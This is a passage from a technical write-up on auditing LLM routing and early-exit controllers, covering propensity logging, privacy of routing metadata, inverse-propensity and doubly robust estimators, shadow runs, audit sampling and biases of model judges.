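OpenTelemetry's generative AI standard is unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the definitions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21. Vendors fill the gaps with their own field names. For example, TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, keeps cost, load balancing and budgets under its own prefix because the standard has no equivalent. An operator who wants to log propensities will also have to add custom fields and document them clearly enough that someone can interpret them a year later.

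Research systems come closer to a full decision record. *RouteJudge* (2026) presents a platform that compares routers by user preference and stores the query, budget, each router's decision, the selected responses, the user's preference, cost and latency. The system in *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) logs the pipeline version and the confidence behind each routing decision. It routes support tickets to queues, not requests to models, but logging confidence would also be useful for a compute controller.

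### Privacy and retention

Someone who sees only which model answered a request can learn something about its topic. Many operators don't log message text and assume the remaining metadata is harmless. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, tested that assumption on 1.7 million real requests. RouteLLM, an open router that chooses between a strong and a weak model, sent requests about harassment and self-harm to the strong model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. For medical requests, the gap was 31 points.

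Routing decisions reveal more about a user as requests accumulate. From 20 decisions, Chen could distinguish users who often asked medical questions from those who never did with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is tentative because the score was below the threshold of 0.75 set in advance and the medical labels had failed a quality check. With a router that chooses by subject, the score was 0.92, which Chen regards as an upper estimate.

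The decision record proposed here would reveal more than the logs Chen studied, because it includes the slice label and the scores as well as the chosen option. Deleting those fields would protect users' privacy from colleagues, but an operator would need them to discover, for example, that requests about self-harm were getting the weaker model. It is better to keep the fields and limit who can see them. Chen found that in organisations using OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, every member can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests, which is much wider access than monitoring needs.

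Hashing the user's identifier, as Maiorano does with ticket numbers, hides the name but still links one person's decisions together. An identifier that changes with each session links only the decisions within that session. The operator then can't tell from these records whether users return, so the operator must count returning users in a separate table that doesn't record topics.

Retention periods have to allow for late scores. OpenTelemetry marks message content as likely to contain personal data and makes recording it optional, and an operator may reasonably want to delete it within a day. But the reviewer in the sample record took six days, so the answer would have been deleted before it was scored. One solution is to keep the text only for requests randomly selected for scoring, restrict access to it, and delete it after scoring.

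The metadata needs an expiry date too. Chen found that Helicone's self-hosted gateway applies its three-month limit only to the text of requests and responses, and that LiteLLM, another gateway, by default never deletes its spending records. Once the scores arrive, an operator can replace individual records with daily totals for each slice and option: the number of requests, the sum of the weights described below, and the sum of the weighted losses. The main estimates can be recomputed from those totals, although in a very small slice they may still describe one person.

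### Weighting the log by propensity

Suppose half of the 10,000 daily legal questions are routine and half are hard. The cheap model would get 5% of the routine ones and 45% of the hard ones wrong, or 25% overall. Suppose also that the router no longer picks at random within the slice. It sends the cheap model 18% of the routine questions and 2% of the hard ones.

| | Routine | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
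| Requests | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Sent to the cheap model | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong answers divided by propensity | 250 | 2,250 | 2,500 |

The cheap model made 90 errors on the 1,000 requests it received, an observed error rate of 9%, but its true error rate across all 10,000 requests is 25%. To correct the estimate, divide each error by its propensity, which is the probability that the controller would send that request to the cheap model. A hard question had a 2% chance of going to the cheap model, so each one that did represents 50 hard questions. The weighted total is 2,500 errors in 10,000 requests, which matches the true rate.

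This is inverse propensity scoring. For *n* requests, where request *i* received option *aᵢ* with propensity *pᵢ* and produced loss ℓ*ᵢ*, the estimated risk of option *a* is:

IPS(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*aᵢ* = *a*] ℓ*ᵢ* / *pᵢ*

The term 1[*aᵢ* = *a*] is 1 if the request received option *a* and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because each request's expected contribution is the loss that option *a* would have produced on it. A request *x* contributes ℓ(*x*, *a*)/*p*(*a*|*x*) with probability *p*(*a*|*x*) and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is *p*(*a*|*x*) × ℓ(*x*, *a*)/*p*(*a*|*x*) = ℓ(*x*, *a*). Averaging over requests gives the option's risk on the whole slice.

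The argument holds only if the recorded propensity is correct and greater than zero for every request. The draw must also depend on nothing that affects the outcome except what went into the propensity. A random number generator guarantees this second condition, which can fail when an employee uses their own judgment to pick requests for the cheap model.

The same method can estimate the risk of an undeployed controller. For a new policy π′, the weight becomes π′(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*)/*pᵢ*. If the new policy is deterministic, the operator divides the loss by the propensity for each request where the policy would have made the logged choice, and counts the other requests as zero.

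Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. Return to the running example, in which the router picks the cheap model for any legal question with probability 0.1, and suppose the operator has labels for 500 legal requests. When each loss is 0 or 1 and the true risk is μ, one term of the sum has variance μ/*p* − μ², so:

standard error = √[(μ/*p* − μ²)/*n*] = √[(0.25/0.1 − 0.0625)/500] = 7.0 percentage points

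An estimate of 25% would therefore have a 95% interval from about 11% to 39%. At a propensity of 0.01, the standard error is 22.3 points. About five of the 500 requests would then reach the cheap model, and each wrong answer would add 20 points to the estimate, so it could be 0%, 20% or 40%, but not 25%. There is a 29% chance that the cheap model makes no errors on the requests it receives, which would make the estimate zero.

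Uneven propensities make the estimate noisier. If the controller chooses the cheap model with probability 18% for routine questions and 2% for hard ones, that model still receives a tenth of the slice, but the standard error for 500 requests rises from 7 to 15 points because a few heavily weighted questions dominate the sum.

### Two ways to reduce the noise

Part of the noise comes from chance variation in how many requests reach the option. Suppose 56 of the 500 legal requests go to the cheap model instead of the expected 50, and it gets 14 wrong. Inverse propensity scoring gives 14 × 10/500 = 28%, although the cheap model got only 25% of its requests wrong. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*:

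SNIPS(*a*) = Σ *wᵢ*ℓ*ᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1[*aᵢ* = *a*]/*pᵢ*

This gives 140/560 = 25%. Unlike the first estimate, the result also can't exceed 100%. The self-normalised estimate generally has a small bias because it is a ratio of two random quantities, but the bias shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If every request has the same propensity, the estimate is a plain average and has no bias, provided at least one request received the option.

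The doubly robust estimator adds a prediction. The operator trains a model *m*(*x*, *a*) to predict the loss of each option from the request's features, applies it to every request, and uses the logged outcomes to correct its mistakes:

DR(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ { *m*(*xᵢ*, *a*) + 1[*aᵢ* = *a*] (ℓ*ᵢ* − *m*(*xᵢ*, *a*)) / *pᵢ* }

The estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the prediction model is right. With correct propensities, the correction removes the model's error on average, however poor the model is, and with a correct model, the correction averages zero even if the propensities are wrong. The operator should fit the model on different requests from those it corrects, because a model that has memorised its training outcomes has no errors on those requests for the correction to measure.

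The three compare as follows on 500 labelled legal requests, using a prediction model that has learned the cheap model's true error rates on routine and hard questions.

| Estimator | Unbiased when | Standard error, propensity 0.1 | Standard error, propensity 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | Propensities are right and above zero | 7.0 points | 22 points |
| Self-normalised | Same conditions, approximately and in large samples | 6.2 points | 22 points |
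| Doubly robust | Propensities are right and above zero, or predictions are right | 5.5 points | 17 points |

The improvements are real but small. No formula can extract much from five requests.

The operator can reduce the standard error further by choosing which requests to label. Only about 50 of the 500 labels belong to answers from the cheap model, and none of the three estimators uses the other 450 to estimate that model's risk. Labeling 500 requests that the router sent to the cheap model would lower the standard error to about 1.9 points. At a propensity of 0.1, the router sends that many in half a day.

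The estimators give each option's risk separately, but they can't give lost-correct risk, which requires both models' answers to the same request. A shadow run can supply the missing answer by running the unused option without showing its output to the user.

### Origins and uses

The methods are much older than language models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) traces propensity weighting to Horvitz and Thompson (1952) and Hájek (1964), its use on logged decisions to Li and colleagues (2011) and Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), and the doubly robust form to Bang and Robins (2005).

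These methods suit compute controllers better than they suit some other language-model problems. Judging a new model from an old model's answers requires the probability that each model would write a given text, and *OTROPE* (2026) notes that commercial interfaces often don't provide these probabilities. A router chooses among a handful of options, and its operator controls the random draw, so the operator already knows the probability of each choice.

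The closest published work is mainly about training routers. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that model and fill in predicted rewards for some of the models not called. They tested this on routing benchmarks. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) also addresses learning a router from observational data. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) use propensities to estimate, without extra generation, how much a system would lose without one of its models, but they do this to train the models.

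*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies the self-normalised and doubly robust estimators to logs from 23 sessions with a deployed health coach, to compare choices of tool and style. That is far too few sessions to establish how well the estimators work, and the choices weren't about computation.

### When an option has no data

Most controllers apply a fixed threshold, so every propensity is 0 or 1. The propensities of Wei and colleagues' router are also all 0 or 1 once it is deployed. Statisticians call this a lack of support.

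These formulas return an error rate even when the log has no outcomes for an option on part of the slice, and that rate can be badly wrong. Suppose the router sends the cheap model a random 20% of routine legal questions and none of the hard ones. On a typical day the cheap model answers 1,000 routine questions and gets 50 wrong. Inverse propensity scoring gives 50/0.2 = 250 errors in 10,000 requests, or 2.5%. The self-normalised form gives 5%, which is correct for routine questions, but the true rate for the whole slice is 25%. The doubly robust estimator has no outcomes with which to correct its predictions for hard questions, so its estimate for that half of the slice depends entirely on the prediction model.

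The operator can detect this problem without labels by averaging the weights *wᵢ* over all requests in the slice. The average should be about 1. In this example it is 0.5, because half the slice had no chance of reaching the cheap model. On 10,000 requests with a propensity of 0.1, chance alone would rarely move the average outside 0.94 to 1.06. The operator can repeat the check within bands of the controller's score to find which scores lack data on the cheap model.

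Some fixed thresholds still allow a narrow comparison between models. Requests just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in the error rate at that point is evidence of a difference between the models. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, to study rules such as exam pass marks. It estimates the difference only for requests near the cut-off.

Lack of support is a worse problem when a controller switches models in the middle of a long task. After the switch, an agent (a model that takes a series of actions) may open different files and face situations that the old log doesn't contain. *The Replay Gap* (2026) finds that replaying logs gives inaccurate estimates for such switches. It also argues that the standard corrections are hard to apply, because the possible actions are free-form text and most have almost no chance of appearing in the log.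 The paper doesn't extend this objection to routing single questions.

### When the propensities are wrong

If the true propensity is 0.1 but an outdated configuration file makes the log show 0.2, inverse propensity scoring halves the estimate of the cheap model's risk on legal requests from 25% to 12.5%. The self-normalised form still gives 25%, because the error cancels between its numerator and denominator. It would not cancel if it affected only some requests.

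For the doubly robust estimator, writing *p* for the true propensity, *q* for the recorded one and μ(*x*) for the option's true expected loss on request *x*, the bias is:

E[(*m*(*x*, *a*) − μ(*x*)) (1 − *p*/*q*)]

The two errors multiply, so the bias is small if either is small. If the prediction model predicts 20% for every question when the true figure is 25%, the estimate is 22.5%. The average weight would again be 0.5, so the check for missing support also detects this fault.

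Operators who never logged propensities can try to estimate them from past choices, but this is much harder than recording one number at decision time and adds another source of error. In the health-coaching study, the probabilities estimated this way for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. *Beyond IPS* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate advertising systems without logged propensities, but the method assumes that an advertisement's results don't depend on which policy selected it, and the paper leaves performance under live traffic to future work.

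A managed router may not expose its propensities. The operator can then place a random draw in front of it. For example, 2% of requests could skip the router and go to an option picked uniformly at random. Those requests have known propensities, so the operator can analyse them on their own.

If the controller draws once per session and sends every later request to the same model, the requests are not independent draws. Suppose the 500 legal requests come from 50 sessions of ten. At a propensity of 0.1, only about five sessions reach the cheap model. Even if that model's errors within a session are unrelated, the standard error of the inverse propensity estimate is about 12 points, compared with 7 for independent draws. An operator who treated the 500 requests as separate draws would report an interval that was much too narrow.

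### When outcomes are missing, or the controller keeps learning

Operators rarely have scores for every request, and the missing ones are seldom random. The cheap model answers 1,000 legal questions a day and gets 250 wrong. If users rate 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, the operator receives 50 bad ratings and 30 good ones, and the apparent error rate is 63% instead of 25%. If users don't notice legal mistakes, the apparent rate is too low.

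An operator who scores a random sample of requests can correct for the sampling by dividing by the chance of being scored as well as by the propensity. That chance may vary by slice as long as the operator records it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a gateway could adjust its sampling rate for users whose requests carry more risk. If the gateway did this without recording the rates, the scored sample would overstate the service's problems.

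When ratings are voluntary, the operator has to estimate the chance of a rating, as the health-coaching study does. This works if the chance depends only on things in the record, such as the language or the length of the session. It fails if wrong answers are rated more often than right ones on otherwise identical requests, because the record doesn't show which unrated answers were wrong.

A bandit router creates a different problem because it keeps adjusting its choices to its own results, which can bias the error rates in its log. Suppose the cheap model's true error rate on legal questions is 25%. The router tries it on one question, drops it for good if the answer is wrong, and tries it once more if the answer is right. A quarter of the time the first answer is wrong and the observed error rate is 100%. Otherwise the observed rate is 50% or 0%, depending on the second answer. The observed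 rate averages 34%, which is too high because the router stops after a wrong first answer, so no later correct answers can lower the rate.

Weighting by propensity removes this bias if the router never drops an option completely and logs the propensity in force at each decision. The usual confidence intervals can still be wrong, for two reasons. They treat requests as independent, but each propensity depends on earlier outcomes. Also, as the router chooses an option less often, the weights on the few requests that still use it become very large. One remedy is to hold the propensities fixed for a week, analyse that week separately, and then let the router update. Another is to reserve a small stream of requests and route them in a way that the router's learning does not change.

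### Deciding where to randomise

An operator can guarantee support by mixing a little uniform choice into the controller. With *K* options and a mixing rate ε, the propensity becomes:

*p*(*a*|*x*) = (1 − ε) π(*a*|*x*) + ε/*K*

Ben-Gal and Tong use this form, and Sridhar and colleagues assume a similar minimum. With two options and ε = 0.02, every propensity is at least 0.01.

Much of the useful randomization can be done near the threshold, where the controller is least sure and a wrong draw does the least harm. Suppose the operator of the earlier router that ranks everyday questions by difficulty is considering moving the cut-off from 90% to 99%. Each day 6,300 requests fall between those two cut-offs, and the cheap model would get 8% of them wrong and the expensive one 5%. Sending a random tenth of them to the cheap model adds about 19 wrong answers a day, compared with 189 if the operator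 moved the cut-off without a test. If the operator can score all 6,300 answers, one day gives an estimated difference in error rate of 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1.

Randomising only near the threshold misses mistakes where the router's score was far from it. The router may have made this kind of mistake when it misclassified tenants' plainly worded questions as everyday ones. Catching such mistakes requires a low rate of randomisation across all scores, even though most of those draws will confirm what the operator already believed.

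The objection to randomising in high-stakes slices is that some users get a worse answer so that the operator can learn. Sending a random 10% of legal questions to the cheap model causes 150 more wrong answers a day than sending them all to the expensive one. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces this to 15 a day, but the operator still needs about 470 scored answers from the cheap model to bring the standard error down to 2 points. Those answers cause about 70 extra errors whether they take half a day or five days to collect. People asking about an eviction haven't agreed to that, and may act on the answer before anyone scores it.

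Most of the harm comes from randomising downwards, from the expensive option to the cheap one. An operator can randomise upwards instead. If the router sends 1,000 legal questions a day to the cheap model, the operator can divert a random 100 of them to the expensive model. This costs money, but those users get better answers on average. If every answer is scored, one day of this would estimate the 15-point difference between the models with a standard error of about 3.3 points.

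Upward randomisation can't show whether the cheap model could safely take over questions that now always go to the expensive one. For high-stakes slices, the operator should test this with shadow runs, because users never see the cheap model's answers in those runs.

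## Running the unused options on a sample of requests

Propensity weighting fails when a controller follows a fixed threshold, and it can't measure lost-correct risk. Shadow runs solve both problems by running the unused options on live requests without showing users the answers.

### The steps of a shadow run

The operator starts by drawing a random sample of requests, called the audit sample. The draw can favour some slices if the operator records each request's chance of selection, but it can't depend on how the user reacted. A sample of complaints, for example, would leave out every error that nobody noticed.

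The service then runs the unused options on the same input that the chosen option received, including the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. It doesn't always have to run all of them. In the running example, measuring lost-correct risk only requires running the expensive model on requests that the cheap model answered, because requests that went to the expensive model have already had full computation. To find wasted computation, the operator instead runs the cheap model on requests that went to the expensive one.

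The shadow answer must not be shown to the user or saved in the conversation history or the response cache. It must also stay hidden from the controller until the controller has decided. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks this by changing the hidden answers and seeing whether the router's choice changes.

Next, a person, a test program or a model judge (a language model that grades answers) scores all the answers without any label showing which option produced them. This matters because labels that name an answer's author can bias a model judge in either direction, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports. Finally, the operator stores the scores beside the decision record, under the same request ID.

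The audit sorts the requests that the cheap model answered into four groups. The error rates in the running example don't determine the size of these groups, so assume an audit finds the following:

| Slice | Both models right | Only the expensive model right | Only the cheap model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Code | 78% | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| Legal | 72% | 18% | 3% | 7% |

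A correct answer is lost when the cheap model handles a request that only the expensive model gets right. Each day the cheap model answers 63,000 everyday requests, 6,000 code requests and 1,000 legal questions, and the service loses 1,260 + 840 + 180 = 2,280 correct answers on them. This puts the lost-correct risk at 2.28%. Without the audit, the operator knew only that it was between 1.5% and 3.97%.

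### Live shadowing, delayed replay and labelled traffic

Live shadowing runs the other option at the same time as the chosen one, so both work from the same documents and state of the world. The operator can also compare their latency and timeouts. But live shadowing adds load when the service is busiest.

Delayed replay stores the request and runs the other option later, for example overnight. This avoids the extra load, but by then the provider may have updated the model or someone may have edited a retrieved document. The operator therefore has to store the retrieved documents and log each model's version. Otherwise, the audit may compare last week's cheap model with this week's expensive one. Replay also requires keeping the text of sampled requests for longer.

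Dong and colleagues recommend a periodic audit that runs both the deployed stopping rule and full reasoning on traffic with known correct answers. The audit doesn't need a judge because the answers are known, and a pass-or-fail check needs few questions. If a random sample of 59 questions contains no losses, the operator can be 95% confident that the risk is below 5%, because a risk of 5% would produce such a sample only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹).

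Labels are easiest to get for questions with short, checkable answers. If the operator audits only those questions, the result may not apply to others, such as a question about a lease.

### An audit budget that favours rare slices

Suppose the operator can audit 1,000 of the cheap model's 70,000 answers each day. A plain random sample would contain about 900 everyday requests, 86 code requests and 14 legal questions. With only 14 legal questions, the estimated share of lost answers would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The operator can instead sample the smaller slices more heavily:

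| Slice | Cheap model's answers per day | Audited | Chance of selection | Losses found | Each stands for | Estimated losses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 63,000 | 400 | 0.63% | 8 | 157.5 | 1,260 |
| Code | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 42 | 20 | 840 |
| Legal | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 54 | 3.33 | 180 |

The sample contains 104 losses in 1,000 requests, or 10.4%, which greatly overstates the overall loss rate because code and legal requests are overrepresented in the sample. To correct for this, the operator divides each loss by the probability that its request was selected. The total is then 2,280 losses in 100,000 requests, which gives the correct rate of 2.28%.

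The heavier sampling lowers the standard error for legal questions from 10 points to 2.2. But it raises the standard error of the overall lost-correct risk from 0.38 to 0.46 points, because fewer audits go to the slice with most of the traffic.

The service must sample requests using whatever slice label is available when they arrive. If the quick labeller mislabels a tenant's question as everyday, it has only a 0.63% chance of selection. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the operator divides by that recorded chance and uses the more accurate later label to assign the question to a slice. But one such loss would add 157.5 to the legal total, so labelling mistakes make the legal estimate much noisier.

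### The cost of the audit and the controller's saving

In the sample decision record, a call to the cheap model cost $0.002. If a call to the expensive one costs $0.022, the controller saves $0.02 on each of 70,000 requests, or $1,400 a day. Auditing 1,000 requests costs $22 for the expensive model's answers and roughly $10 for a model judge at about one cent per pair. The audit therefore uses a little over 2% of one day's saving.

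Human review of all 1,000 pairs, at an assumed $3 per pair, would cost $3,000 a day, more than twice what the controller saves. Reviewing 50 pairs a day would cost $150, or 11% of the saving. A practical audit therefore uses a model judge for most pairs and people for a small share.

The precision of an audit depends on the number of requests audited and hardly at all on total traffic, so audits are relatively more expensive for small services. A service with 1,000 requests a day and the same mix would save $14 a day, and its cheap model would answer only ten legal questions a day. The operator would need a month to collect 300 of them, even by auditing every one.

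The audit also compares the money saved with the correct answers lost. On everyday requests, the controller saves $1,260 a day and loses 1,260 correct answers, or $1 per lost answer. On legal questions, it saves $20 a day and loses 180, or about 11 cents per lost answer, which few operators would knowingly accept.

Running the cheap model on requests that went to the expensive one costs much less. Bringing the standard error down to 2 points takes about 470 legal questions, and shadow runs on them would add 94 cents of computation, plus the cost of scoring. Shadow runs would also avoid the roughly 70 extra errors that users would get from random routing.

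### One reasoning trace covers every earlier stop

Auditing a router with five models takes up to four extra model runs per request. Auditing an early-exit controller takes less compute, because the full reasoning trace contains the text the model had written by each earlier point where the controller could have stopped.

Dong and colleagues read those points with what they call probes. They copy the trace up to a checkpoint, close the reasoning, add the words "Final answer:" and let the model write one line. The original trace stays unchanged, so the model can continue it. In their question about Allen's age, the full trace ran to 1,060 tokens, and the provisional answers became correct at 512 tokens. Each of the seven probes took four or five tokens, so together they added about 3% to the trace.

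That single record shows the outcome of every rule that stops at one of those checkpoints. The operator can also test an undeployed rule by applying it to the stored probes. Across the study's models and tasks, probing at every checkpoint increased reasoning tokens by 0.8% to 7.2%.

When the live controller stops early, the audit can resume the same trace. If it stopped at 256 tokens, the model needs to generate only the remaining 804. Both answers then share their first 256 tokens, so chance differences in how the reasoning began can't explain why they differ.

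The overhead is this low only if the operator runs the model and can reuse the stored state of the computation. An interface that charges for input again would bill 3,072 tokens of repeated reasoning for the seven probes. At a quarter of the output price, these would cost as much as 768 output tokens, or nearly three quarters of the cost of the trace. If the provider hides the reasoning, the method isn't available. It doesn't work for effort settings either, because a low-effort answer is not a high-effort answer cut short, so the operator has to run each level separately.

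A probe's answer may also differ from the one a user would get. On grade-school arithmetic, R1-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model, answered 79% of questions correctly in its normal response but only 66% when probed at the end of its reasoning, because it did much of its working in the response. For the study's two Qwen3 models, the gap was at most 2 points on three of the tasks. Dong and colleagues also capped probes at 48 tokens, which is enough for a number but not for legal advice. To audit long answers, the operator would have to generate a complete answer at each checkpoint, which takes much more compute.

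Stored probes predict rates better than they predict individual outcomes. When Dong and colleagues served new traces for the same questions in a live engine, their learned rule stopped where the records predicted in only 53% to 58% of requests, but the overall share of requests stopped early was within 5 percentage points of the prediction.

### How much history to use

An operator who has collected audits for months must decide how many to use. Including older audits reduces random error, but they may describe models that no longer exist. Suppose the operator audits 300 of the cheap model's legal answers a day, and an update raises the lost share from 18% to 28%. A seven-day average has a standard error of 0.8 points, but on the day after the update it would be 19.4%, because six of the seven days predate the change. A one-day average would be about 28%, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

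Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, analyse this trade-off for a router that learns from audits. The service audits each request with probability ρ, runs every model on it, and fits its predictions to the audits among the last *W* requests. With high probability, the error of those predictions is at most:

*c* √(*sL* / (ρ*W*)) + Σ Δ

Here *s* is the number of request features that affect the outcome, *L* is a factor that grows slowly with the size of the problem, and *c* is a constant. The first term is sampling error. The window contains about ρ*W* audits, so this error shrinks as the window grows or audits become more frequent. Each Δ is the largest change in any model's expected quality or resource use from one request to the next. The second term adds up these changes over the window, so it grows with the window's length.

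Over *T* requests with a total change of *V*, the two terms contribute roughly *T*√(*s*/(ρ*W*)) and *WV* to the value lost. The window that minimises their sum is proportional to:

(*T*√(*s*/ρ) / *V*)^(2/3)

More drift calls for a shorter window, and so do more frequent audits, because the operator then collects enough data sooner. With the best window, the combined loss is proportional to (*V*/ρ)^(1/3), so halving the loss requires eight times as many audits. An operator can't calculate the best window exactly, because *V* is unknown until the changes have happened. The model also doesn't count audits against the service's budget, so an operator can't use it to tell when another audit stops being worthwhile.

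Lee and Wong tested the idea only in a synthetic simulation, with no real models or users. It had 4,800 requests, four simulated models and fixed limits on computation and latency. Each request had 28 features, of which seven affected the quality of the answers. The mix of tasks and the quality of some models changed abruptly after requests 1,600 and 3,200. The service audited 28% of requests, and all of the first 400. Lee and Wong compared routers by the total value of their answers, as a share of what a router that always knew the models' true average performance achieved:

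| Router | Audits used | Share of the ideal router's value | Computation used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | Last 700 requests, seven features | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Rolling, all features | Last 700 requests, 28 features | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| Full history | All requests so far, seven features | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Frozen | First 400 requests only | 96.9% | 98.4% |

The frozen router did worst, which supports continuing to audit and update. But the rolling router's total was indistinguishable from that of the router that kept all its data, so the results don't show a benefit from discarding old audits. All four routers used the same share of their computation budget, so a chart of computation use would not have shown which one was out of date.

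Lee and Wong say the simulation doesn't establish how large the gains would be with real language models. It assumes unbiased audits and abrupt changes, but real scorers can share errors and real drift can be gradual. Its 28% audit rate would also be impractical for many services. In the running example, it would mean 28,000 audits a day. A 700-request window at that rate contains about 196 audits, which the example's budget of 1,000 a day would collect in less than five hours.

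### A production tool

The automatic router in LiteLLM's gateway supports shadow runs. According to Lo's *Shadow Evaluations*, the operator chooses one access key and the percentage of its traffic to sample. The gateway runs a second model on each sampled request, and a judge compares the two answers without knowing where they came from. In forward mode, users get their current model while the router runs in the shadow, which helps the operator decide whether to adopt the router. In reverse mode, the router serves users while a fixed baseline runs in the shadow, which tests whether the router is still good enough. An evaluation job stops after 200 judged responses by default and can't exceed 2,000.

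The only published results are the vendor's own. On 143 responses from LiteLLM's traffic, the judge preferred the current model in 11.9% of cases and rated the router equal or better in the rest. Judging cost $1.55. With so few responses, the 95% interval for the 11.9% runs from about 8% to 18%, even assuming the responses are independent.

The 88.1% does not measure accuracy, because two wrong answers can tie and a tie counts in the router's favour. The results are split by complexity tier, but if those tiers come from the router's own classification, a legal question that it misclassified as simple would count as simple. The tool also never samples requests for which the customer has turned on log redaction, so it can miss the sensitive traffic that an operator most needs to check. The default judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also answers complex requests in Lo's sample configuration, so it could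 bias the comparison if it favours its own answers.

### Errors and biases of model judges

A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share of answers that a judge will mark correct as:

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

where θ is the true accuracy, *q*₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Take a judge with *q*₁ = 95% and *q*₀ = 70%. On legal questions it would report an error rate of 21.3% for the cheap model, whose true rate is 25%, and 11.5% for the expensive one, whose true rate is 10%. The gap between the models shrinks from 15 points to 9.75. In general, the judge multiplies the true gap by *J* = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.65 here.

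If the operator knows *q*₀ and *q*₁, solving the equation for θ recovers the true accuracy:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / *J*

People have to score some of the same answers to estimate the two rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both the human-scored sample and the main sample.

The correction can fail when the judge is better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. Suppose the judge catches 70% of the expensive model's wrong legal answers but only 40% of the cheap model's, perhaps because the cheap model sounds confident. An operator who calibrated the judge only on the expensive model would calculate an error rate of 13.5% for the cheap model, just over half the true 25%.

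Fiedler found differences of this size in real data. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An operator should therefore have people score a sample from each option, and ideally from each slice. Another method, PPI++, also did well in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the human scores for each model and uses the judge's scores only to adjust them.

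Judge errors distort lost-correct risk even more when real losses are rare. Only 2% of the cheap model's everyday answers are lost. If the judge above errs independently on the two answers, the measured rate will be 6.3%, mostly because the judge sometimes rejects a correct cheap answer and accepts a correct expensive one. In a sample of 400, it would flag about 25 losses, but only about five would be real, and it would miss about three others. Having people check those 25 pairs would cost $75 and remove the false alarms. People would still need to check a random sample of the unflagged pairs to estimate how many losses the judge misses.

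Judges can also respond to features unrelated to correctness. The best-known example is preferring whichever answer comes first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 of 29. Only GPT-4o-mini's result differed significantly from chance. Both are old, cheap models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

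Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models as judges. These models return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text, and cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges. All eight changed some verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. An operator could use such a model to audit more requests, but would first have to test it for bias on the service's own traffic.

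Lukassen and colleagues compare how often a verdict changes after an irrelevant edit with how often it changes when the judge gets the same prompt again. If swapping the answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, about 8 percentage points come from the order. A changed verdict is also a useful reason to ask a person. Four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) agreed with the reference answer on only 47% to 51% of pairs where a swap changed the verdict. They agreed on 60% to 69% of the other pairs, so a stable verdict doesn't prove that the judge is right.

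Some of the judges' biases could be mistaken for differences between slices or options. Earlier studies cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges that score one answer at a time tend to give lower marks to text in less widely used languages, so a slice in one of those languages might look riskier than it is. Studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models from their own family, although part of this preference can reflect better answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives reason for particular caution with the legal slice. When language models decided legal disputes, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Grading an answer is a different task, but it also requires weighing legal arguments.

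Where an objective check exists, it avoids most of these problems. The operator can run code against tests and compare extracted data with the source, then reserve judges and human reviewers for answers that no program can check.

### Two runs of the same option

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so an audit would find apparent losses even if the controller had no effect. Suppose the expensive model always fails on 6% of legal questions and fails half the time on another 8%, for an overall error rate of 10%. If the operator runs it twice on every question, the first answer will be wrong and the second right 2% of the time, which looks like a lost-correct risk of 2%.

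The operator can measure this baseline by running the chosen option a second time on part of the audit sample. Random variation adds as many gains as losses on average, so it doesn't bias the estimated difference in accuracy between two options. But it does add to the measured lost-correct risk, which therefore overstates how much is lost because of the controller's choices.

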